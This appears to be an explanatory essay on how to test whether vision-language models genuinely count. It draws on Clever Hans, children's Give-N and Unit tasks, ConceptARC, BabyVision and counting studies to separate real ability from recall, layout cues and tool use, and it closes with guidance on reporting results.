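The second control showed that Hans relied on sight. Wearing large blinders, he was right on 6 percent of the 35 trials in which he could not see the questioner and on 89 percent of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both sets of trials, so discomfort does not explain the difference. Pfungst kept another 11 trials separate because he could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner.

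Separating out that third category changes the result of an earlier series with smaller blinders. Hans was right on 24 percent of the 25 trials in which he certainly saw nobody, and on 72 percent of the 39 doubtful ones. Pooling the two groups, as von Osten did, gives about 53 percent, which makes it look as if Hans could often answer correctly without seeing anyone. A control that only partly removes a cue can therefore seem to support the wrong explanation.

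Pfungst watched von Osten and found that the cue was a movement of the head. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped.

Two smaller observations about Hans also apply to models. Hans tapped 3 in all sorts of conditions, so Pfungst gave little weight to a correct 3. The Give-N rule limits wrong uses of a number for the same reason. And in a test of calendar dates where the questioner was not supposed to know the answers, Hans got 4 of 14 right, but his keeper was standing there and knew those four.

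### Children who pass with gaps

Some children who answer "how many?" correctly after a count are only following a rule of repeating the last word of the count. Sarnecka and Carey (2008), in *How Counting Represents Number*, tested for this by counting a set that the child could not see and then asking how many there were, so the child could rely only on the words. Among the 73 children, aged two years ten months to four years three months, many who could not give larger numbers on the Give-N task still answered with the last word.

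Failing to repeat the last word of a count is not good evidence of ignorance either. Sarnecka and Carey recount that Gelman asked undergraduates how many blocks were in a set of 18. All of them counted, but only one repeated the last word.

A child who passes Give-N by counting out six lemons may still not know that each number word means one more than the word before it. Sarnecka and Carey devised the Unit task to test this. The experimenter puts, say, four items in a box, tells the child that there are four, adds one and asks whether there are now five or six. In *Starting small*, Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues (2021) report that children who had passed Give-N were right only 67 percent of the time for sets of four and five, where guessing would give 50 percent. The average would be the same if a third of the children knew the answer and the rest guessed.

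*Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?* (Davidson, Eng and Barner, 2012) tested 84 children who met Wynn's criteria for knowing the cardinal principle. Many did not know which of two numbers in their counting range was larger, or that neighbouring numbers differ by one. They did better with numbers around 5 than around 25, even if they could count past 30. *To infinity and beyond* (Cheung, Rubenson and Barner, 2016) tested 100 children aged four to seven and found that they did not apply the "one more" rule to all the numbers they could count to until about age five and a half or six, roughly two years after they had learned to count sets accurately.

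Even on the Unit task, a child might succeed without using the order of the number words, by picturing four fish, adding one to the picture and recognising the result as what people call "five". If so, children who fail Give-N should still succeed with the few numbers they know. Schneider and colleagues gave the task to 76 children, 52 of whom had not passed Give-N, and found that the children who had not passed could do it for small, familiar numbers. Giving a test to subjects who ought to fail it is a good way to find out whether it measures something other than what was intended.

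A weakness of their version is that the experimenter always added one fish, so the smaller of the two options was always correct. Sarnecka and Carey's task also includes trials where two items are added, which a child who just picks the next number word will get wrong.

### Other ways to get the right number

The table lists ways a model might get a number right without a general grasp of number, and a test for each.

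| Where the answer may come from | Test | Result that supports this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| the usual number of such things | change the number in a familiar picture | the model still gives the usual number |
| a memorised layout | scatter the items, or remove one from the layout | accuracy falls, or the answer stays the same with an item missing |
| test items in the training data | make new items of equal difficulty | accuracy is lower on the new items |
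| writing about the test | keep the set-up and change the correct answer | the model gives the textbook answer |
| a visual cue, such as item size | vary the cue independently of number | the answers move with the cue |
| an external counting tool | switch the tool off | accuracy falls |

### Pumas with five legs

A model can correctly answer that a puma in a picture has four legs without using the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a test of five VLMs on ordinary pictures and altered versions, such as a puma with five legs. Every model answered questions like "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" correctly for all the ordinary pictures, but average accuracy on the altered ones was 25 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

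The yes/no question alone cannot distinguish a model that recalls the usual number from one that simply prefers "yes", because the right answer was "yes" for every ordinary picture and "no" for every altered one. A preference for "the same" created a similar problem in the conservation tests. A tester could also ask whether the animal has five legs. A model that prefers "yes" will say "yes" for both pictures, while one that recalls the usual number will say "no" for both.

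Counting questions avoid this problem. On these questions, about 75 percent of the models' answers matched the usual number. When the researchers removed the background, that share fell by about 41 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 21 points. So the background was prompting many of the recalled answers, and without it the models replaced only about half of those answers with correct counts.

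An extra leg may also be hard to see, especially behind other legs. A useful control puts five legs of the same size and spacing on an unfamiliar object, such as an invented piece of furniture. If the model counts those correctly but still answers four for the puma, recall is the likely cause of the error.

### Familiar layouts and familiar tests

Parti's 3 × 3 grids for "nine" suggest that a model can link a number word to an arrangement. People do this too, since few adults count the dots on a die. The link is a problem for the tester when the model's answer depends on the arrangement. The most informative picture is one that almost matches the arrangement, such as a 3 × 3 grid with one item missing. A model that answers 9 has recognised the grid but missed the gap. Scattered pictures alone are less informative, because scattering also makes items harder to track.

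Training data can help a model pass a test even if it doesn't contain the test items. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell lists both contamination, where the items are in the data, and what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, where the model pieces together an answer from similar questions. Contamination is easy to avoid in number tests because a program can draw new dot pictures in seconds. Approximate retrieval is harder to avoid because the new pictures still come with a well-known question, as in any version of Piaget's test that uses two rows of coins.

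Mitchell describes a way to test for this, from her work with Martha Lewis on letter puzzles. In the original puzzles, the solver has to work out, for example, how "pqrs" should change if "abc" changes to "abd". Lewis and Mitchell made versions that reordered the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

A number test could use the same idea by giving the model an invented list of 12 number words and asking it to count objects with them. A model that has only learned which English words go with which pictures should fail. But a model could also fail because it can't recall the new list, so the tester should first check that it can say which invented word follows which.

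### Counting mixed shapes

A transfer test checks whether an ability carries over to material unlike what the subject has already passed. For number, an obvious choice is to mix different kinds of item.

*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reports a test with 1 to 20 shapes of one, two or three types. The VLMs had particular trouble with larger numbers of objects and with several types in one picture, and even the best was only modestly accurate. The wrong answers of the more accurate models also tended to have smaller relative errors (the error divided by the true number).

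These results count against a general counting ability in those 2025 models, but accuracy can also drop on mixed sets because the model has to give more answers per picture. Suppose a model has to count three types of shape separately and has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each count right. It will get all three right in only 0.9³, or 73 percent, of the pictures, even if mixing the shapes doesn't make them harder to count. Asking for the total number of shapes avoids this problem. The tester should also keep the total the same, so that 12 circles are compared with 12 mixed shapes.

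Campbell and colleagues' results for objects that all looked different show that variety doesn't always hurt performance. But a set of four circles, four squares and four triangles still contains identical items that a model could confuse, so a tester should include both mixtures with repeated items and mixtures without them.

### Correct grids and unintended rules

Another approach is to ask the model or person what rule they used to solve a problem. The grid puzzles that Mitchell's group gave to models and people come from ConceptARC, a benchmark of 480 puzzles on 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) judged whether each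 stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

The three models date from 2025. The results below are for grids given as text, with the models free to run Python code.

| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% |
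| People | 73% | about 7% |

Mitchell's talk gave rounded versions of these shares. The human share is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human share would be 26 percent, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than the one in the table.

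One of Claude's unintended rules resembles the non-numerical cues in number tests. The task was to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which presumably matched the bottom shape because the shapes on top hid part of it. The rule worked for all the examples and would also have worked for the puzzle's other test grids, so more grids of the same kind would not have exposed it.

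A stated rule may not be how the model got its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in over 90 percent of cases, but if an intended and an unintended rule both lead to the same correct grid, the match can't show which one the model used. The rules also varied when the models attempted 48 of the puzzles three times, falling into the same category all three times in only about 55 percent of the cases that could be compared. A tester should therefore treat a stated rule as a hypothesis and build a new item on which the intended and unintended rules give different answers, such as a stack where the bottom shape is not the sparsest.

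Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer open-weight models on 1,600 new puzzles. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on them. A program generated the new ones, 100 for each concept, with ten test grids per puzzle instead of three. The models again received the grids as text.

Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B both did worst in the "Count" category. Qwen3.5-27B got 33 percent of the test grids right in that category, compared with 63 percent overall, and Gemma-4-31B scored 28 percent, compared with 58 percent overall. "Count" puzzles require the model to work out what to count and then draw an exact grid, so a model that can count a row of squares could still fail them.

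Even the best model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. If successes were spread at random, an accuracy of 63 percent per grid would produce ten correct answers in only about 1 percent of puzzles. If the model either had the right rule or solved no grids, it would get all ten right in 63 percent of puzzles. The actual result is in between, so the model probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles, and for others had a rule that worked only on some grids or made mistakes in applying it. Testing each puzzle with only three grids would have hidden much of this pattern.

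Mondorf and colleagues scored the grids and not the stated rules, so their results do not show whether unintended rules have become rarer.

### When a tool does the counting

Access to Python raised o3's accuracy from 6 to 29 percent when it received the ConceptARC grids as pictures. Its accuracy on text versions was about 76 percent with or without Python. Claude and Gemini gained less than two percentage points each on pictures. Beger and colleagues report that the models often used computer-vision software to make up for their difficulty reading the grids.

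A model can use the same kind of software to count. Whether that is a shortcut depends on what the tester wants to claim. To show that a product can count the eggs on a conveyor belt, the tester should leave the tool on, because it is part of the product. But a number that comes from a script is no evidence that the model can perceive how many eggs there are. To test that, the tester has to switch the tool off and check the log to make sure that no code ran.

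The hardest claim to assess is that a model understands counting. A model that writes a program to find each egg once and add one each time shows that it knows a correct procedure, which is more than a child knows who has only learned to answer "how many?" with the last number word. Calling a ready-made function shows much less. In both cases, the tester can secretly change the result to check whether the model knows what it means. If the picture has four eggs and the tool returns 9, a model that can count four eggs by itself should notice the error. A model that reports 9 is relying on the tool, as Clever Hans relied on cues from his questioner.

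Tools also make their own errors. A script may count two touching eggs as one, so a tester who lets the model use one should include touching eggs as well as spaced ones.

### One correct answer and its variants

Suppose a model answers 12 for a photograph of a full egg carton with two rows of six. It may have counted the eggs, recalled that egg cartons hold a dozen, or recognised the two rows of six. To find out which, the tester switches off the model's tools and takes new photographs, 50 for each number of items in each variant. The tester varies the distance to the camera so that the model can't infer the number from the size of the items.

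The next table shows the answers expected from recall and from layout, followed by invented accuracy scores for two models. A dash means that there is no clear prediction for that explanation.

| Variant | Correct answer | Recalled number | Familiar layout | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full carton | 12 | 12 | 12 | 98% | 98% |
| Carton with one egg missing | 11 | 12 | 12 | 96% | 22% |
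| Full carton with an extra egg on top | 13 | 12 | 12 | 94% | 16% |
| Scattered eggs | 11, 12 or 13 | 12 | – | 94% | 40% |
| Two rows of six walnuts, no carton | 12 | – | 12 | 98% | 90% |
| The same rows with one walnut missing | 11 | – | 12 | 96% | 30% |
| Scattered eggs, keys and spoons | 11, 12 or 13 | – | – | 93% | 36% |
| Eggs shown one at a time | 11, 12 or 13 | – | – | 94% | 38% |

In the last variant, each egg has its own picture, and some pictures are empty so that the model can't just count the pictures.

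The two models look equally good on the original item. Model A's results support the claim that it abstracts number over this range, because its accuracy hardly changes with the kind of item, the arrangement or the way the tester presents the set. The small differences could easily be chance, since two scores can differ by up to nine points with 50 pictures per variant and a true accuracy of 95 percent. The tester should also check that A's few errors fall on both sides of the right number and do not cluster at 12.

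Model B's wrong answers are more revealing than its scores. If 36 of its 39 errors on the carton with a missing egg are "12", miscounting alone does not explain them. Model B could be giving the number it associates with egg cartons, or the number it associates with that arrangement of rows. The walnuts help separate these explanations because they are not in a carton. Model B does well on two full rows of walnuts and badly when one is missing, so layout explains at least part of its success.

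A third model might match A on everything except the eggs shown one at a time. This would suggest that it can recognize number despite changes in the items' appearance and arrangement, but not despite changes in how they are presented. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should repeat the variant with two or three eggs, because the model may have trouble combining several pictures whatever the number.

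## What the results allow one to claim about a model

If a model counts the eggs correctly in every variant of the carton test, one lucky answer can't explain the result. What else one can claim about the model depends partly on whether tests made for children measure the same abilities in models.

### Are child tests valid for models?

One reason for doubt is that models and children receive different inputs. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give arithmetic as an example. Language models process text in tokens, and a common number such as 100 can be a single token, so in a sum like 100100100 + 999999 the model doesn't get separate digits to line up. Models that seemed bad at sums with large numbers did much better once researchers reduced the effect of tokenization.

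Another reason is that models may not learn things in the order children do. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying and colleagues discuss the false-belief test, in which a child predicts where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. Psychologists use it to find out when children reach a milestone in understanding other minds. The test covers only a small part of that ability, and one review found 220 tasks and measures for it. Some researchers gave such tests to language models and concluded that the ability had emerged. The test items are well known, so they were probably also in the training data.

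Give-N is also a milestone test, and it relies on the order in which children learn the number words. Ying and colleagues warn that a model may have one ability without the others that accompany it in people.

A third objection is that a benchmark's official answers may not match the answers people give. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks and found that their answers matched the official ones only 69.7 percent of the time on average. Most of the questions were about subjects such as humour, morality and social situations, where there may be no single right answer. This is less of a problem for number tests, though people can still disagree about whether to count an apple that is half outside the picture.

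Voudouris and colleagues recommend that researchers follow the example of animal psychologists, who have had the same problem for over a century, rather than give up on such tests. Early studies suggested that dogs could not keep track of a reward that an experimenter moved out of sight in a container. Later research found that the container had distracted the dogs, and several other measures now suggest that they can keep track of the reward.

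Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers are quick to question a model's successes but rarely ask whether a failure is misleading. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide an ability:

- **Extra task demands:** The test requires something unrelated to the ability, such as writing coordinates in a particular format.
- **Too little computation:** The model has to answer at once, although it could solve the problem if it generated some reasoning first. GPT-5 mini's counting range, for example, shrank when Jia and colleagues tested it without hidden reasoning.
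- **Interference:** Another process in the model competes with the right one. Small networks that have learned a general method for a kind of addition can still give wrong answers because of sums they memorised earlier. A model's memory that pumas have four legs might interfere with its count in the same way.

Whether a weakness is only an obstacle to showing an ability depends on which ability is being claimed. Millière and Rathkopf recount that Webb and colleagues replied to Lewis and Mitchell that letter puzzles with a reordered alphabet require counting positions in it, so the GPT models' failures might reflect poor counting rather than poor reasoning by analogy. That is a reasonable defence of the models' ability to draw analogies, but poor counting can't excuse a failure on a counting test. In a conservation test, miscounting the coins is again an obstacle, because the test is meant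 to show whether the model understands that rearranging the coins doesn't change their number.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's success just because the model uses a different method from people. A model that has memorised a long list of sums can't add, but one with a general method can, even if no person would use that method. They argue that human abilities are a good place to start looking but should not be part of the definition, even if humans are the only clear example of such abilities.

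These replies are convincing, but they support some claims better than others. It is true that the model gave the right number for 48 of 50 pictures, no matter how little it resembles a child, but the claim that it knows the cardinal principle needs a separate argument, because psychologists usually infer this knowledge from the test by relying on what they know about children.

### Why a matching score does not give a model an age

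Suppose a child and a model each see ten pictures, one for each number of objects from 1 to 10, and both get five right. The child is right on 1 to 5 and wrong on everything larger, while the model is right on 1, 3, 4, 8 and 10. Only the child's result gives any reason to expect success with another set of three and failure with a set of twelve.

Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" performance, which matches people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which also requires similar errors and uncertainty. Describing a model as "like a four-year-old" claims that its performance is human-like, but an accuracy score can show at most that it is human-level. In the conservation tests, for example, most models failed the trials that a four-year-old who judges by length would pass.

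*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on basic visual tasks, such as following a line through a tangle or finding the odd one out. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, models were compared with 80 children on a shorter version of the test. Three-year-olds scored about 40 percent, Gemini 3 Pro Preview about 45, six-year-olds about 65 and twelve-year-olds about 88. Most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds.

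Comparing Gemini's eyesight to a four-year-old's describes its average score and very little else, because no four-year-old has the same combination of abilities. On the full test, Gemini got 83 percent on one task that involves following lines and 13 percent on another. Chen and colleagues also report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures.

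Even a comparison of accuracy is fair only if people and models take the test under similar conditions. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study in which people handled complicated sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher first gave models a few examples, they matched or outperformed the people.

Adapting a test for models can also make children's scores unusable for comparison. *BabyVLM-V2* turns the vision-related parts of the NIH Baby Toolbox, a standard set of tests for young children, into ten tasks for models. The project's web page explains that the original tests involve interaction with the child and often use cartoons. A small model trained from scratch on recordings of infants' experiences beat GPT-4o on some of the new tasks. This result is interesting for research on learning from limited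 data, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o has a lower developmental age than the small model.

To support the claim that a model is "like a four-year-old", a tester would have to give children and the model the same pictures and comparable instructions, then show that both make the same kinds of error. If the claim is also about development, the tester needs evidence from the model's training.

### Do models learn number in the same order as children?

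*Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (Wang and Varma, 2026) examines whether ResNet-50's representations of number and geometry change during training as children's do during development. ResNet-50 is a widely used network trained to label photographs, with no explicit training on number.

For number, they looked for signs of a "mental number line", on which numbers are harder to tell apart when close together or large, much as Weber's law predicts for sets. They found that the network developed such a line as it trained, in a way that matched children's development.

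Wang and Varma compared the network with people of different ages on seven groups of geometric concepts. Its progress matched human development for four of them, including topology and Euclidean geometry, but not for symmetrical figures, mirror-image figures or geometric transformations.

So a network can share part of a child's path without anyone designing it to, but this is weak support for assigning knower levels to VLMs. The number result concerns a rough sense of quantity becoming more precise, which might happen in many systems that improve with training. The small networks of Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues changed in a similar way. Knower levels concern number words, which ResNet-50 does not learn. The geometry results also show that a match on one set of concepts doesn't guarantee a match on another.

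A better test would be to save copies of a VLM throughout training and give each copy the same number tasks. If the model nearly always learned to produce two objects before three, and to count before learning that the order of counting doesn't change the total, its results on one task would be a better guide to its results on the others. Outside testers can't do this with most commercial models because they only have access to the finished version.

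### "This model counts accurately"

A claim about accuracy doesn't need any of these assumptions about development, but it can still be misleading. For example, when Jia and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for a number without having it mark the objects, it did very well on two sets of pictures and much worse on a third.

The last column of the table gives a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method. It is roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the result.

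| Pictures | Exactly right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 dots or simple shapes | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87–99% |
| Photographs of 2–10 objects | 83 of 90 | 92% | 85–96% |
| Photographs of 8–80 objects | 51 of 100 | 51% | 41–61% |
| – of these, 8–25 objects | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60–86% |
| – of these, 26–60 objects | 17 of 40 | 43% | 29–58% |
| – of these, 61–80 objects | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% |

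"This model counts accurately" summarizes only the first two rows well. Averaging the three sets would not help, because the result would mostly depend on how many pictures of each kind the researchers had chosen. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the other strong model in the study, also dropped to about 20 percent (9 of 40) on photographs of 61 to 80 objects.

Larger numbers are only part of the difficulty. The model made two mistakes on the dot pictures, which had up to 60 dots. One of these mistakes was on one of the three pictures where dots could touch. On photographs of 8 to 60 objects, it was right 59 percent of the time. Photographs differ from dots in many ways, including overlap, lighting and unclear boundaries, and we can't tell from these scores which matters most.

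The size of the errors is another clue. On photographs of 8 to 15 objects, the model was right 15 times out of 20, but its average error over all 20 was 3.5 objects, so the five wrong answers were off by about 14 on average. On photographs of 16 to 25 objects, it also made five mistakes, but they were off by only about one. An error of 14 when there are at most 15 objects doesn't look like losing track during a count. The model may have counted the wrong things in a few photographs, or the annotators may have left out objects that it included. Finding out would require looking at those photographs.

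A true version of the claim would be "In October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at low reasoning effort, gave the exact number for 96 percent of pictures with up to 60 dots or simple shapes and 92 percent of photographs with 2 to 10 objects. It gave the exact number for about half of photographs with 8 to 80 objects, including 4 of the 20 with more than 60."

This version of the claim leaves out the word "understands", which it doesn't need. Before adding it, a tester has to rule out other explanations for the model's success, such as recalling numbers or recognizing familiar layouts.

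### How many pictures a claim needs

A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails on a fraction f of all pictures of some kind, its chance of getting n pictures right in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for f:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 correct answers out of 20, f, the upper limit on the model's failure rate, is 0.139. A model that fails on almost 14 percent of pictures would still answer all 20 correctly one time in twenty. With 100 correct answers out of 100, the limit falls to about 3 percent. Getting it below 1 percent requires 299 correct answers and no mistakes.

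Suppose a packing company wants a model to check egg cartons and tries it on 20 of them. A model that miscounts one carton in eight has a 7 percent chance of getting all 20 right, so the company could buy it and then find mistakes every day.

The formula assumes that the pictures are independent and typical of the ones the claim is about. Showing a model the same carton 20 times mostly tests how it handles that carton. Twenty photographs taken in the same light with the same camera are better, but they still reveal little about how the model would perform in other warehouses.

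In the test with photographs of 2 to 10 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on all 30 photographs with eight, nine or ten objects but on only 6 of the 10 with seven. Jia and colleagues think that such drops in accuracy may come from models recognising arrangements instead of counting. But Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20 also did badly on the same ten photographs, with 5 and 6 right. Seven may be a difficult number for these models, or a few of the photographs may be difficult or mislabelled. Testing the models on new photographs of seven objects would help to show which explanation is right.

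Small differences between models call for the same caution. On the 100 photographs of 8 to 80 objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 52 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro 51 times, which is too close to show which one counts better.

### A gap in basic vision that later models narrowed

AI models proved major open conjectures in mathematics in 2026, but that doesn't show that they can count logs in a photograph. People always learn to count before they learn advanced mathematics. Models don't have to learn in that order, and a model that writes proofs works mainly with text and symbols.

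The results BabyVision reported in January 2026 are an example of this unevenness. Chen and colleagues collected pictures similar to those in children's textbooks and standard vision tests, and wrote 388 questions that require little language or knowledge. Adults averaged 94.1 percent. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2.

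Several of the tasks involve counting:

| Task | Adults | Best or leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Count clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Count identical patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% |
| Count blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% |

"Counting" can include other skills. Some of the blocks are hidden behind others, so a model that counts every visible block correctly will still get the wrong answer unless it can work out where the hidden ones are.

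By July, these scores were out of date. The announcement of Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) lists BabyVision scores of 90.5 percent for Claude Fable 5, 88.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7 for Kimi K3. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.2 percent, compared with 14.2 for Opus 4.5 in January. The best score was less than four points below the adult average.

The July models could run Python code, which lets a model enlarge or measure parts of a picture, so their scores are not directly comparable with the January scores. But Python probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. It added between 4 and 23 points to Claude Fable 5's score on four other vision tests in Kimi's table, while the best BabyVision score rose by 41 points between January and July.

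The January results are therefore not evidence that current AI sees worse than a six-year-old, but it is also too early to say that the gap in counting has closed. Kimi gives only the total score, which does not show how well the newer models count hidden blocks or how they do without Python. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also have successors, for which no BabyVision scores seem to be available.

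### Do number tests predict performance in practical use?

No published study appears to have shown that a VLM's score on a developmental number test predicts how well it will count stock on a shelf, pills in a tray or animals in a field. Such a link is plausible, since a model that can't count 12 separate dots is unlikely to count 12 overlapping boxes reliably. Still, even a test that measures a real ability may be of little help in choosing a model for a particular job.

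Jia and colleagues did not set out to answer this question, but their scores allow a rough check. Across the nine models, accuracy on dots correlates at 0.86 with accuracy on the photographs of 8 to 80 objects. The correlation falls to 0.17 without the two strongest Gemini models, which did far better than the rest on both. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 72 percent of the dot pictures and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 36 percent, yet they scored 24 and 23 percent on the photographs.

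Accuracy on the photographs of 2 to 10 objects was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.68 among the same seven models. Seven models are too few to rely on, but the result fits the advice to test a model on pictures like those it will handle. Even these photographs only approximate practical use, because nobody was using the answers for a practical task.

High scores on basic vision tests don't guarantee good results on professional work either. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45 percent and the newer GPT-6 Astra 71 percent on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts such as survival curves and contour maps. Sol had scored 88.9 percent on BabyVision with Python. Chartography also requires professional knowledge and is probably much harder, so the lower scores don't prove that BabyVision is a bad predictor. To find out, researchers would need to give both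 tests to many models and check whether those that do better on one also do better on the other.

The right measure of accuracy also depends on the job. On photographs of 61 to 80 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rarely exactly right, but it missed by only 6.2 objects on average, or roughly 9 percent. An error of that size could be acceptable to a shop deciding whether to reorder, but not to a pharmacy.

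Anyone who plans to use a model for counting should collect a few hundred pictures from the actual task, have people count the objects, and decide in advance how large an error is acceptable. Developmental tests can then help explain the model's mistakes. If it miscounts boxes only when they touch, for example, spacing them out may be easier than finding a better model.

### What to report

A report should describe what the model did, under which conditions, and what the testers did not check. The table lists the minimum to report, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in Jia and colleagues' study as an example.

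| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The task the model performed, such as naming a number or producing a set | Naming the number of objects in a picture |
| Range | Set sizes and kinds of picture, with the number right and the number tested for each | Up to 60 dots in the main set and 200 in an extra one; photographs of 2 to 80 objects |
| Controls | The other explanations tested, and the important ones left untested | Tested with mixed shapes, distracting dots and touching dots; not tested with hidden reasoning switched off |
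| Error types | The size and direction of the errors, and the step where they arose if known | When tagging crowded photographs, it skipped 29 of every 100 objects and double-counted about 2 |
| Version and date | The exact model, settings, tools and date | Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning effort, temperature 0, October 2026 |

If the report compares the model with people, it should state who those people were, which pictures they saw and what instructions they received. The result applies only to the version tested, so the tester has to run the test again before making the same claim about a new version.
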